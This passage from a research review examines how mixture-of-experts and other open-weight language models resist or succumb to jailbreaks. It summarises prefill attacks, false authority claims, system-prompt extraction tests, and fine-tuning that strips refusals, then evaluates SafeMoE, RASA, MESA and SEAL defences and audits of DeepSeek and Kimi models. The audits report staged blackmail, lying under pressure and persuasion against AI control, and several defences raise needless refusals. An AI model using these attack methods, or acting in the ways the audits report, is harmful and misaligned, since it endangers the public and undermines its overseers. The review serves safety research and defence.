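Total parameter count does seem to matter for some of what a model represents internally. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trains probes, which are small classifiers, to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The error for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was 0.044. The trend among dense Qwen3.5 models predicts 0.089 for a model of its active size and 0.028 for one of its total size, so it performed like a dense model somewhat smaller than its total size. If harmfulness is represented in the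 same way as truth, an MoE model might recognise a harmful request about as well as a fairly large dense model. It might still not refuse, since the experiments on harmfulness and refusal directions found that recognising harm and refusing are separate.

### Sparse against dense

Struppek and colleagues suggest that MoE design may explain an exception in their results, but it is unclear which of two exceptions they mean. They first mention Qwen3-2507 Thinking, whose larger models were more vulnerable, and then Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was slightly more robust than the dense Qwen3-32B. They then write that "the former" uses an MoE architecture, unlike the dense models in other families. Read literally, "the former" is Qwen3-2507 Thinking, which would link sparse design to *lower* robustness. But they go on to recommend MoE design as a promising direction for robustness research, which makes more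 sense if they meant Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The other families in the size comparison also include MoE models, namely both gpt-oss models and the full DeepSeek-R1. These three had any-attack rates of at least 99%, with the gpt-oss models skipping their reasoning, so sparse design gave them no evident protection. Qwen3-2507 Thinking does not isolate the effect of sparse design. Its smallest model is dense and the other two are sparse, but attack success kept rising from the smaller sparse model to the larger one.

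Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B are the most closely matched pair in the study because they have similar total parameter counts and are from the same generation. The table also includes the dense 14-billion-parameter model for comparison.

| Setting | Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | Qwen3-32B (dense) | Qwen3-14B (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning: plain requests, any of 115 | 24% | 66% | 40% |
| With reasoning: prefills, any of 115 | 90% | 98% | 96% |
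| With reasoning: prefills, best kind | 53% | 82% | 55% |
| Reasoning skipped: plain requests, any of 115 | 6% | 9% | 8% |
| Reasoning skipped: prefills, any of 115 | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Reasoning skipped: prefills, best kind | 87% | 91% | 89% |

The MoE model was more robust than the dense 32-billion-parameter model when both reasoned before answering. When they skipped their reasoning, the difference nearly vanished, although the experts and routers were the same. The advantage therefore seems to depend on how the two models reason about harmful requests, which training shapes directly. The dense 14-billion-parameter model also matched the MoE model on the best kind of prefill, so the 32-billion-parameter model may be the unusual one. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen put that model through the full sequence of post-training, but trained the 30B-A3B model and the dense models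 up to 14 billion parameters to imitate larger ones.

The jailbreak prompts in *SAFEX* gave the opposite result for the same pair, lowering refusals much more in Qwen3-30B-A3B than in Qwen3-32B. The MoE model looks more resistant to prefills but less resistant to those prompts, which is hard to reconcile with any general effect of sparse design.

A second pair of models, from the Qwen3.5 generation, differs little. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tested the dense Qwen3.5-27B on 403 harmful requests and 19 rewordings of each, including persuasive versions and translations. The model complied with 17% of the originals and 25% of the rewordings. They repeated the test on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and describe the results as similar. In *JailBound*, transferred attacks also succeeded about equally often on these two models.

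Any two models can be expected to differ somewhat in their vulnerability to jailbreaks, even when their design is identical. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares small models trained the same way, prompt by prompt. In a typical pair of 1-billion-parameter models, the correlation between their vulnerabilities was 0.81 after correction for measurement noise, so chance events in training had made them vulnerable to somewhat different prompts. A sparse and a dense model could differ on a particular set of attacks for the same reason. Distinguishing this variation from an effect of the experts would require several independently trained models of each design.

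## Experiments that change the system prompt or the training

In the comparisons of small and large models, how developers had trained a model often mattered as much as its size. Other experiments keep the model the same and change either its training or only its system prompt. A system prompt takes almost no effort to write, but anyone who runs the model can delete it. Changes made by training are stored in the weights and included in every copy, though anyone who downloads a copy can train it again.

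### Safety instructions in the system prompt

An instruction in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests can make refusal more likely without changing the model's weights. If a jailbreak works through competing objectives, such an instruction makes the model's tendency to follow instructions partly favor refusal.

In their runs without steering, Marbut and colleagues gave each model the same harmful requests with and without a safety prompt. A short instruction to refuse cut the share of requests that Mixtral 8x7B answered from 46% to 8%. OLMoE-1B-7B still answered about a third, and a longer safety prompt worked less well on it.

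The short prompt cut the odds of a harmful answer about tenfold for Mixtral and about threefold for OLMoE. OLMoE uses only about a billion parameters per token and may simply be worse at following instructions, especially long ones. Arditi and colleagues' results for Llama 2 and Qwen showed that the effect also varies among dense models.

An attacker who writes the system prompt can leave out the safety instruction, so the relevant figure for someone running Mixtral on their own machine is 46%, not 8%. Safety prompts help when someone other than the attacker controls them, such as a business that lets its customers send only user messages.

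### When instructions conflict

On a hosted service, the text that a model receives may come from several parties. OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy" ranks messages from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and tool, where a tool message is text returned by a program that the model has called. The model should follow an instruction only if it does not conflict with a higher-ranked one. For example, it should refuse a user's request to break a safety policy in the system message. OpenAI reports that training on such conflicts makes models follow safety policies in system prompts more closely.

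OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in this way. A hosting company can put its own rules in the system message and let business customers write only the developer message, which ranks below it. The gpt-oss model card (2025) compares the two models with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, on tests in which a user message tries to override a higher-ranked instruction. The table gives the share of attempts that each model resisted.

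| What the user message tries to do | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Trigger a phrase without meeting a secret condition | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Extract a phrase that the system message forbids | 91.2% | 79.3% | 93.7% |
| Extract a password that the system message protects | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| Extract a phrase that the developer message forbids | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% |
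| Extract a password that the developer message protects | 100.0% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini on these tests, although they resisted known jailbreaks about as well, with 96 to 99% of responses acceptable under OpenAI's policies. OpenAI concludes that system messages may protect developers less with gpt-oss than they protect OpenAI with o4-mini. The evidence is indirect, because the conflicts tested involve passwords and phrases instead of dangerous requests. The larger gpt-oss model beat the smaller one on five of the six tests, by up to 25 points, but the two differed by no more than two points on known jailbreaks. Size, or a difference in training that came with it, seems to have helped more with obeying the system message than with resisting known jailbreaks.

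The hierarchy ranks messages by their position. A model receives only text and the markers around it, so it cannot check who wrote a message, and whoever runs the weights chooses both the text and the markers. A model that obeys its system message more reliably may therefore also be more reliable at obeying a system message written by an attacker, including one that falsely claims authority.

### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

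Someone with the weights can also train a model to comply. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) used jailbreak-tuning, which combines a jailbreak prompt with fine-tuning on harmful examples. They applied it to an open-weight DeepSeek model and to the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every StrongREJECT request, and the highest average harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, every model scored above 80%.

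The DeepSeek model in this experiment was a dense 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Murphy and colleagues tested the full R1, a 671-billion-parameter MoE model, only with jailbreak prompts, about a dozen of them. R1 seemed somewhat less robust than the other models, particularly to requests about fraud, vandalism and cybercrime. Most of the prompts weakened refusals far less than fine-tuning did.

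The researchers also found reasons to distrust the highest scores. One fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. They therefore reported a lower-scoring version whose answers they had read and found detailed. PAIR, one of the prompt attacks, sometimes made a request milder, and the judge still scored the answer as harmful. This supports the suspicion that PAIR's rewriting explains some of its apparent success.

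Before testing their defence, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned eight MoE models with a few hundred harmful examples. For the three smallest, they mixed these examples into an ordinary dialogue-summarising task. For the other five, they used harmful examples alone and also measured the effect on a revised version of the MMLU knowledge test.

| Model | Total parameters | Unsafe responses before | Unsafe responses after | Knowledge test before | Knowledge test after |
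|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 billion | 0% | 62% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 14.3 billion | 3% | 49% | not reported | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 0% | 70% | not reported | not reported |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 2% | 84% | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 1% | 67% | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 41.9 billion | 2% | 83% | 83.3% | 80.7% |
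| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 7% | 79% | 90.4% | 89.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 7% | 78% | 78.9% | 66.5% |

Among the five models fine-tuned only on harmful examples, the larger ones were no harder to jailbreak. Mixtral 8x22B lost 12 points on the knowledge test and gpt-oss-20b lost 8, while the drops in the other three were small enough to be partly chance on a 570-question test. Crude fine-tuning can therefore cause a noticeable loss of ability, or "jailbreak tax", but often does not.

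The experiments needed between one and four data-centre GPUs. Mixtral 8x22B has a twentieth of Kimi K3's parameters, so fine-tuning K3 would need more GPUs. At four bits per parameter, K3's weights alone would fill eighteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, and training would need further memory. That is too much hardware for most individuals, but a company or a well-funded group could rent it.

OpenAI ran a more careful version on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. The company used reinforcement learning to reward answers to unsafe prompts, which it describes as a highly effective way to remove refusals. It then trained one copy of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither reached what OpenAI calls "High" capability. The biology copy beat the average human score on troubleshooting virology experiments, but fell short of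 strong experts at finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols.

OpenAI thus assumed that attackers would remove the refusals and asked how much harm the model could do without them. Murphy and colleagues recommend the same assumption for every model that people can fine-tune. The case for release then depends on the model's limited ability, which has to be tested again for each stronger model. OpenAI's case also rested partly on the fact that Kimi K2 and Qwen3's reasoning model had already reached a similar level in biology.

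### Side effects of harmless fine-tuning

Most people fine-tune open-weight models for useful purposes, but even this can weaken refusals. Kim and colleagues trained OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ordinary instructions and answers. All three became more likely to answer harmful requests, though the increase was much smaller than after training on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues' account of shallow safety training suggests one reason. If refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of a response, training on examples that always open with a helpful answer can change how the model predicts those tokens.

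Kim and colleagues propose routing drift as another reason, one that applies only to MoE models. They found this drift during harmful fine-tuning, and it also occurs when the training data are harmless. But the correlation between drift and unsafe responses is weak evidence that drift caused them, because almost anything that changes steadily during training would also correlate with them.

Harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals. In the GateBreaker experiments on sibling models, a coding model had lost most of its refusals before any attack, but three adapted versions of gpt-oss-20b had kept nearly all of theirs. The source of the training answers may matter, since *Safety Mid-Training* found that fine-tuning dense Qwen3 models on another model's answers made them more vulnerable. A company that adapts an open-weight model therefore has to repeat the original developer's safety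 tests on its own version.

### SafeMoE: holding the routing steady

To limit routing drift during fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues' SafeMoE first records how the original model routes 100 harmful requests. It then adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = KL(original routing weights ‖ current routing weights), averaged over requests and layers

The method uses only the last token of each request, and to save time it usually applies the penalty once per pass through the training data. Before comparing the weights, it divides the router's scores by a number τ. A τ below one concentrates the penalty on the top experts. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 gave weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With τ = 0.5, the scores become 4, 2, 0 and −2, and the first two weights change to 0.86 and 0.12, leaving about 0.02 for the other two experts combined.

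With this penalty, the eight models in the table gave unsafe responses to between 0% and 8% of requests after harmful fine-tuning. With a simpler defence, adding safe examples to the training data, the rate was 46% for OLMoE, 25% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 11% for Qwen1.5-MoE. SafeMoE added about 2% to the training time and lowered performance on the intended task by at most one point. On gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral 8x22B, it also prevented some of the drop in the knowledge-test score.

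Kim and colleagues' main results cover useful tasks and harmful requests, but not needless refusals. Liang and colleagues measured these with harmless requests worded like harmful ones when they compared SafeMoE with their own method. SafeMoE increased the share of these requests refused from 17% to 22% on OLMoE and from 5% to 23% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also gave little protection against jailbreak prompts, raising the share of harmless responses by only 4 to 8 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since SafeMoE preserves a model's existing refusals and does not teach it new ones.

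SafeMoE works only if the person running the fine-tuning chooses to use it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could apply it to every job, and an honest developer could use it to avoid accidents. An attacker who has downloaded the weights would leave it out. Even with the penalty applied, the RASET attack kept most of its success.

### RASA: retraining the experts that jailbreaks reach

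RASA is the method with which Liang and colleagues trained only selected experts to resist jailbreaks. It chooses them using pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim: a plain version that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. Each expert then gets a score:

score = (share of jailbreak prompts using the expert) − (share of plain prompts using the expert)

RASA scores each expert by the share of jailbreak prompts it runs on minus the share of plain prompts it runs on (40% and 15% give a score of 0.25). It then trains the highest-scoring 10 to 15% of experts in each layer so that the model refuses the jailbreak prompts. This step alternates for three rounds with one that adjusts the router so that jailbreak prompts follow much the same routes as plain ones.

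The router step alone does not make a model safer. When it was used alone on OLMoE, the share of harmless responses fell from 47% before any training to 18% for one type of jailbreak, and from 10% to 8% for another. The step seems to help mainly by limiting side effects, although leaving it out clearly increased needless refusals in only two of six tests.

Liang and colleagues trained models against three types of jailbreak: FlipAttack, which scrambles the text; DeepInception, which nests the request in stories; and persuasive rewriting. Training on all three raised the share of harmless responses from 10–47% to at least 98% on OLMoE, and from under 10% to 100% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The improvement carried over to new harmful requests from StrongREJECT, where OLMoE gave harmless responses to 87–99% of prompts using the same three types of jailbreak.

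Training protected the models much less consistently against types of jailbreak it had not included. When the researchers trained each model on one type and tested it on the other two, harmlessness rose in six of the twelve cases and fell in the other six. Only two of the rises exceeded ten points. These results do not support the researchers' claim of steady improvement on unseen types.

Their comparisons with other ways of training the same model suggest why. The table shows OLMoE after training on FlipAttack alone.

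| What the training changed | Harmless, FlipAttack | Harmless, DeepInception | Harmless, persuasion | Harmless requests refused | School arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% | 62% |
| Experts that RASA selected | 100% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 66% |
| Randomly chosen experts | 100% | 96% | 84% | 34% | 73% |
| All parameters | 99% | 100% | 98% | 72% | 19% |

Training randomly chosen experts protected much better against unseen jailbreaks than training the ones RASA selected, but it also caused more needless refusals. Training the whole model protected best, but the model then refused most harmless requests and failed most arithmetic problems. Apparently, training only the experts RASA selected taught the model to refuse one kind of disguised request, while the cruder methods taught it to refuse almost anything suspicious. RASA avoids this by training on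 several attacks at once, but doing so raised needless refusals to 24% on both models, from 17% on OLMoE and 5% on Qwen. Scores on general tests changed little.

An attacker who knows about the defence might try to avoid the retrained experts. Liang and colleagues built a suffix search that rewards both compliance and avoiding those experts. It succeeded on 85% of attempts against the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after RASA. This test is harder than those used for most defences, but it covers only one search method on one small model.

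Attacks spread over several turns remain difficult to defend against. When a system of cooperating AI agents planned and adapted the conversation, none of OLMoE's responses were harmless without RASA, compared with 20% with ordinary RASA and 45 to 55% with a version designed for conversations.

RASA and SafeMoE also change different layers. In OLMoE, which has 16 layers, 86 to 96% of the experts that RASA selected for training were in the first four layers. Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the routing most in the later layers of the same model, and that protecting only the second half of the layers worked about as well as protecting all of them. These findings can both hold if the wording of a jailbreak disturbs early routing, while fine-tuning disturbs later layers, where harmful and harmless requests are easier to tell apart.

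### MESA: spreading refusals across more experts

If refusals depend on a few experts, training others to refuse as well should make the model harder to break. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, treat this as a problem of where to add the new behaviour at least cost. Experts that already run often on harmful requests have little left to gain. Experts that rarely run need large changes to the router before it will use them, and altering them seems to damage other abilities. MESA therefore prefers experts in between. It ranks each one by how often it runs on a mixture of safety-related and ordinary text, from f = 0 for the most used to f = 100 for the least used, and assigns a cost:

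C(f) = 1 / [(f + a)(100 − f)²]

The cost is lowest at f = (100 − 2a)/3. With the values of a that Sun and colleagues chose, this minimum falls a fifth of the way down the ranking in DeepSeek-V2-Lite (a = 20) and just over a quarter of the way down in Qwen3-30B-A3B (a = 10).

The theoretical argument against changing rarely used experts largely assumes its conclusion. The researchers show that the expected damage from changing an expert is limited by how often it runs, p, multiplied by how sharply errors grow when its parameters change, Λ. They then assume that Λ rises faster than p falls. If Λ = p^(−1.5), for example, the product is 10 for an expert that runs 1% of the time and 1.4 for one that runs half the time. Their experiments are better evidence, because changing rarely used experts did reduce the model's ability.

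MESA balances these costs against staying close to the original routing, using a technique from optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost way to turn one distribution into another. For a harmful request, each expert's target routing weight is proportional to its old weight times e^(−C/ε), where C is the expert's cost and ε controls how far the routing may move. Suppose two experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and C/ε is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The products are 0.22 and 0.40, which rescale to 0.36 and 0.64. For ordinary requests, MESA sets the cost to zero, so the target is the original routing. It trains the router towards these targets while training the selected experts, 10 to 15% of the total, to respond safely.

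The table compares MESA with ordinary fine-tuning and with STAIR, a method that uses preference training and the model's reasoning. WildJailbreak and Strata are collections of jailbreak prompts, and the PAIR column uses StrongREJECT requests that PAIR rewrote.

| Model and training | Safe, WildJailbreak | Safe, Strata | Safe, PAIR | School arithmetic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, original | 43.4% | 70.5% | 52.1% | 56.0% | 46.2% |
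| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7% | 92.0% | 75.1% | 16.2% | 34.4% |
| STAIR | 83.6% | 93.0% | 76.4% | 15.5% | 31.2% |
| MESA | 90.9% | 95.0% | 73.5% | 66.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 75.3% | 88.0% | 66.8% | 96.7% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0% | 88.5% | 87.2% | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| STAIR | 98.6% | 87.5% | 98.7% | 93.4% | 68.2% |
| MESA | 97.7% | 99.0% | 90.7% | 96.4% | 69.4% |

MESA's clearest advantage is in preserving ability. Ordinary fine-tuning made DeepSeek-V2-Lite fail most arithmetic problems, as training all parameters did to OLMoE in Liang and colleagues' experiments. MESA improved DeepSeek-V2-Lite's arithmetic, but it lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores by 6 points on programming and about 5 on a difficult science test. Against PAIR, STAIR protected both models better than MESA did, and about a quarter of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's responses were still unsafe after MESA.

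Choosing the right experts seems to matter less than controlling the router. When Sun and colleagues trained the selected experts and the router of Qwen3-30B-A3B, apparently without MESA's routing targets, the model solved only 49% of the arithmetic problems. With full MESA, it still solved 96%. Training only the router of DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised its WildJailbreak score from 43% to 60%, and the rest of the gain required changing the experts. RASA's router step achieved nothing alone, probably because it only made routes consistent, whereas MESA's router also learned from examples of safe responses.

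The tests on altered models only partly support the idea of spreading refusals across experts. When Sun and colleagues disabled the five or ten experts that ran most on harmful requests, models trained with MESA usually resisted better than the original model or models trained with *SAFEX*. That may be a mild attack, since te Lintelo and colleagues silenced about a fifth of a model's experts on average. Jiang and colleagues' token-by-token search for unsafe routes failed on every request to DeepSeek-V2-Lite after MESA, but it also failed on every request after ordinary fine-tuning and after STAIR, neither of which tries to spread refusals.

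Sun and colleagues' benchmarks do not measure needless refusals either. A model that refused every request mentioning a weapon would score well in all three safety columns and lose nothing on arithmetic. RASA and SafeMoE both increased needless refusals, so MESA probably does too.

### Whether the defences survive retraining

None of this shows that SafeMoE, RASA or MESA can withstand an attacker who retrains the model. SafeMoE works only if whoever trains the model agrees to use it. Liang and colleagues consider only attackers who write prompts, and Sun and colleagues test prompts, disabled experts and altered routing. Their methods train the model to refuse, and the fine-tuning experiments give no reason to think those refusals would survive further training.

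Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, did test this for a related defence. SEAL trains only the shared experts, which always run. It leaves each original weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

W′ = W + BA

Because B and A are thin, SEAL trains at most 0.25% of a model's parameters. A variant, SEAL++, also discourages changes to neurons that already respond strongly to harmful requests. Meng and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and defended models on a few hundred harmful examples. The table shows attack success rates, using whichever variant resisted this fine-tuning better.

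| Model | Original | With SEAL | Original, retrained | With SEAL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 27.5% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3% | 8.5% | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% | 1.7% | 53.2% | 33.8% |

SEAL reduced attack success after retraining by 8 to 29 points, but the defended models still answered between a third and seven eighths of the requests. The retraining was also brief. An attacker could keep training a model that still refused, so the lower rates may show only that SEAL makes the attack take longer. General test scores fell by no more than 1.4 points on average, and again the tests did not cover needless refusals.

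Protecting one part of a model can also weaken another. Meng and colleagues disabled safety-related neurons in the routed experts of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both in the original model and in a version defended with SEAL. Plain harmful requests then succeeded 5.9% of the time on the original and 13.2% with SEAL, while jailbreak prompts succeeded 38.2% of the time on the original and 49.1% with SEAL. The researchers suggest that training the model's small shared expert may have disturbed the routing on which other refusals depended. In the retraining test, however, every defended model did better than its original.

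For models already released, an attacker can get round all of these defences more easily by keeping the original weights instead of switching to the safer version.

Other methods prepare a model to resist later fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues cite several, but these need careful adjustment for each task. Murphy and colleagues suggest models that lose their abilities when someone tries to fine-tune them, but present this as a direction for research rather than a working safeguard.

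OpenAI filtered some harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects out of gpt-oss's pretraining data to limit what an attacker could recover from the model. Removing the refusals would not restore knowledge the model never acquired, although an attacker could supply it through further training or web searches. OpenAI's own biology version had further training and web search, and still stayed below the company's threshold. There was no unfiltered copy for comparison, so this result does not show how much the filtering contributed.

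## Audits of the largest open-weight models in use

Researchers tested SafeMoE, RASA, MESA and SEAL on models with at most 141 billion total parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about eleven times as many, and Kimi K3 has about twenty times as many. Most of the evidence on refusals in models this large comes from audits, in which outsiders test a released model roughly as a customer would use it, usually through a hosting company's API.

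An audit tests a whole service, so its result depends on the model's weights, the system prompt, any filters the host has added, and whether the model reasons before it answers. This makes audits realistic but hard to interpret. When a harmful request fails, the auditor often cannot tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They then tried three attacks that need no knowledge of machine learning.

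| Attack | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt written for DeepSeek-V3.2 | User message | about 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | User message and system prompt | about 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefill | User message, system prompt and start of the response | about 150 minutes | 99.6% |

No attack's success rate fell below 98% in any domain. The write-up does not give the number of requests or describe the judge, so the small differences between the three rates mean little. It reports that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, which suggests a low jailbreak tax.

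The attack that needed the least access and time worked as well as the other two. An ordinary customer could have used it, and any filters DeepSeek ran on its API did not stop it.

The public prompt also clearly transferred, since it worked on V4-Pro unchanged. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to DeepSeek's safety training had failed to address a known weakness. That is the simplest explanation, but the two models may also represent requests similarly, which Angell and colleagues linked to transfer. Testing the same prompt on large models from other developers would help distinguish the two explanations.

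Six months later, FAR.AI found a similar pattern in Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With one short prefill, identical for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. The earlier study of 50 open-weight models had got Kimi K2 Thinking to answer every request, but only by trying 115 prefills on each. A single fixed prefill is easier to use, and its success cannot come from trying many prefills.

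The two rates show that K3.1 Pro rarely starts a harmful answer but almost always finishes one that someone else has started, as the shallow-training account predicts. Repeating a request could also help an attacker. If every direct request had an independent 0.3% chance of succeeding on each try, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in 115 tries.

Moonshot had also tried to limit what K3.1 Pro could do once its refusals failed. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Moonshot noticed that this extra training had steadily improved the model's ability to exploit software flaws, although nobody had intended it to. Before the open release, the company removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

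Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills with an in-house test that gives the model three attempts to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

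Moonshot's result is unusually informative because OpenAI had no unfiltered copy of gpt-oss to compare with the filtered one. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks Moonshot's model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far more capable than its predecessor. One likely reason is that writing exploits depends heavily on general programming skill. Data removal of this kind therefore does little to make up for refusals that one prefill can bypass.

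### One prompt on 23 models

FAR.AI designed or chose its attacks for particular models. Another way to compare models is to give them all the same prompt. In 2025, a researcher building monitors for AI agents found by accident that a prompt written to generate examples of misbehaviour also worked as a jailbreak after small changes. The researcher tried it on 23 models from seven providers without tuning it to any of them. The prompt combines techniques already in the literature, and the researcher has not published it.

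Each model received ClearHarm's 179 requests both directly and inside the jailbreak prompt, with reasoning off or minimal and, where possible, also with reasoning set to high. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the responses on the StrongREJECT rubric. Only a perfect score counted as a success, so the success rates exclude partial help. Angell and colleagues used a much lower threshold of 0.5.

High reasoning made both Kimi models tested much more resistant. On Kimi K2.5, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 23.5%, or from 178 requests to 42. On Kimi K3, it fell from about 20% to zero. K3 explicitly called the prompt a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning traces, which suggests that reasoning let it recognise the attack before answering. But reasoning can also lead a model to comply. In the 42 cases where K2.5 still gave a harmful answer, its reasoning was about two and a half times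 as long, and it argued, for example, that the information was already public.

Reasoning did not make several other models more resistant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was just as vulnerable with it, and the extra reasoning made its harmful answers more detailed. Reasoning did make Gemini 3 and 3.1 more resistant, so Google may have changed how it trains models to reason about safety. The prompt succeeded almost every time on the DeepSeek models. Reasoning evidently helps only when it addresses whether to answer, which depends on training.

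With its reasoning switched off, Kimi K3 failed on a fifth of the requests. This higher failure rate is the relevant one for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can switch off its reasoning. Similarly, in Struppek and colleagues' earlier experiments with gpt-oss, prefills worked far better when the models had to skip their reasoning.

Newer models generally resisted the prompt better. Kimi K3 improved on K2.5, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, was also fairly resistant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every request, while three more recent Claude models answered none. However, the researcher had begun reporting the prompt to developers in September 2025, and someone else had independently published a similar one. Developers may have trained newer models against prompts of this kind, in which case the improvement is little evidence of resistance to attacks they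 have not seen.

The researcher also repeated the test on some of the older models, without reasoning, removing one component of the prompt at a time. One component mattered for nearly all of these models, another mattered for none, and the importance of the rest varied by model. The same prompt can therefore succeed on two models for partly different reasons, and training against one component might protect one model but not the other.

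A jailbreak can make a harmful answer less likely. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests when asked directly, usually adding that the information was well known, but it answered none of them when they were placed in the jailbreak prompt. The jailbreak prompt presumably looked suspicious enough to trigger a refusal or a filter that the plain request did not.

Kimi K3's zero does not mean that it resists jailbreaks in general. The BBC report *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) describes how the security company Mindgard jailbroke two other Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, in July. Mindgard's founder said that the models would then discuss any topic and offer harmful suggestions of their own. Moonshot began an internal review. The report gives no success rates, so it does not show how reliably the jailbreak worked.

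Kimi K2.6 had nevertheless scored 100 out of 100 for jailbreak resistance in a comparison that the cloud company Ubicloud ran using standard benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 93.5, although FAR.AI's three attacks on it almost always succeeded. A high score on well-known attacks may show only that developers have trained the model against those attacks, and an attacker needs just one prompt that the developers missed.

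### Kimi K3 on two hosts

The service used to reach a model can change an audit's result as much as the choice of attack. In August 2026, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 through two services. The first was Moonshot's own, with reasoning on and the company's filter active. The second was run by Together, an American company that hosted the official weights with reasoning off and no filter.

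| What the audit measured | Moonshot's service, reasoning on | Together, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused or blocked | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe prompts refused or blocked | 98% | 86.5% |
| Attempts to persuade people of clearly harmful things | 0% | 58% |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine control of AI | 7% | 95% |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score when under pressure to lie | 0.94 | 0.51 |

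The first row shows why refusals and filtering need separate counts. Moonshot's service returned empty responses to most of the harmless prompts, and to 93% of the harmless questions in a biology set. A model that refuses normally writes a refusal, so empty responses suggest a filter. On Together, the same weights refused only 4% of harmless prompts, so counting the empty responses as refusals would make Kimi K3 look far more cautious than it is.

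Agarwal treats the results from Moonshot's service as a lower bound on K3's misbehaviour. The filter and the reasoning setting changed together, so the audit does not show how much of the difference comes from hosting. The 23-model test suggests that reasoning alone can matter a great deal for K3. Running K3 on Moonshot's service without reasoning and on Together with reasoning would largely separate the two effects. The refusal-test figures in the audit's appendix also differ from those in its main text, so the exact percentages in the first two rows are uncertain.

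A different problem with the audit's jailbreak test is that it probably didn't include any jailbreaks. The K3 run used 313 prompts, exactly the number of requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, so the test probably sent each request once, unmodified. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored as the safest of the four models, with 0.032 on the StrongREJECT scale, where zero means no harmful help, compared with 0.048 for Kimi K3, 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the test used only direct requests, V4-Pro's low score is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that it refuses them, but doesn't measure how it responds to jailbreaks.

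### Refusals and hacking ability in government tests

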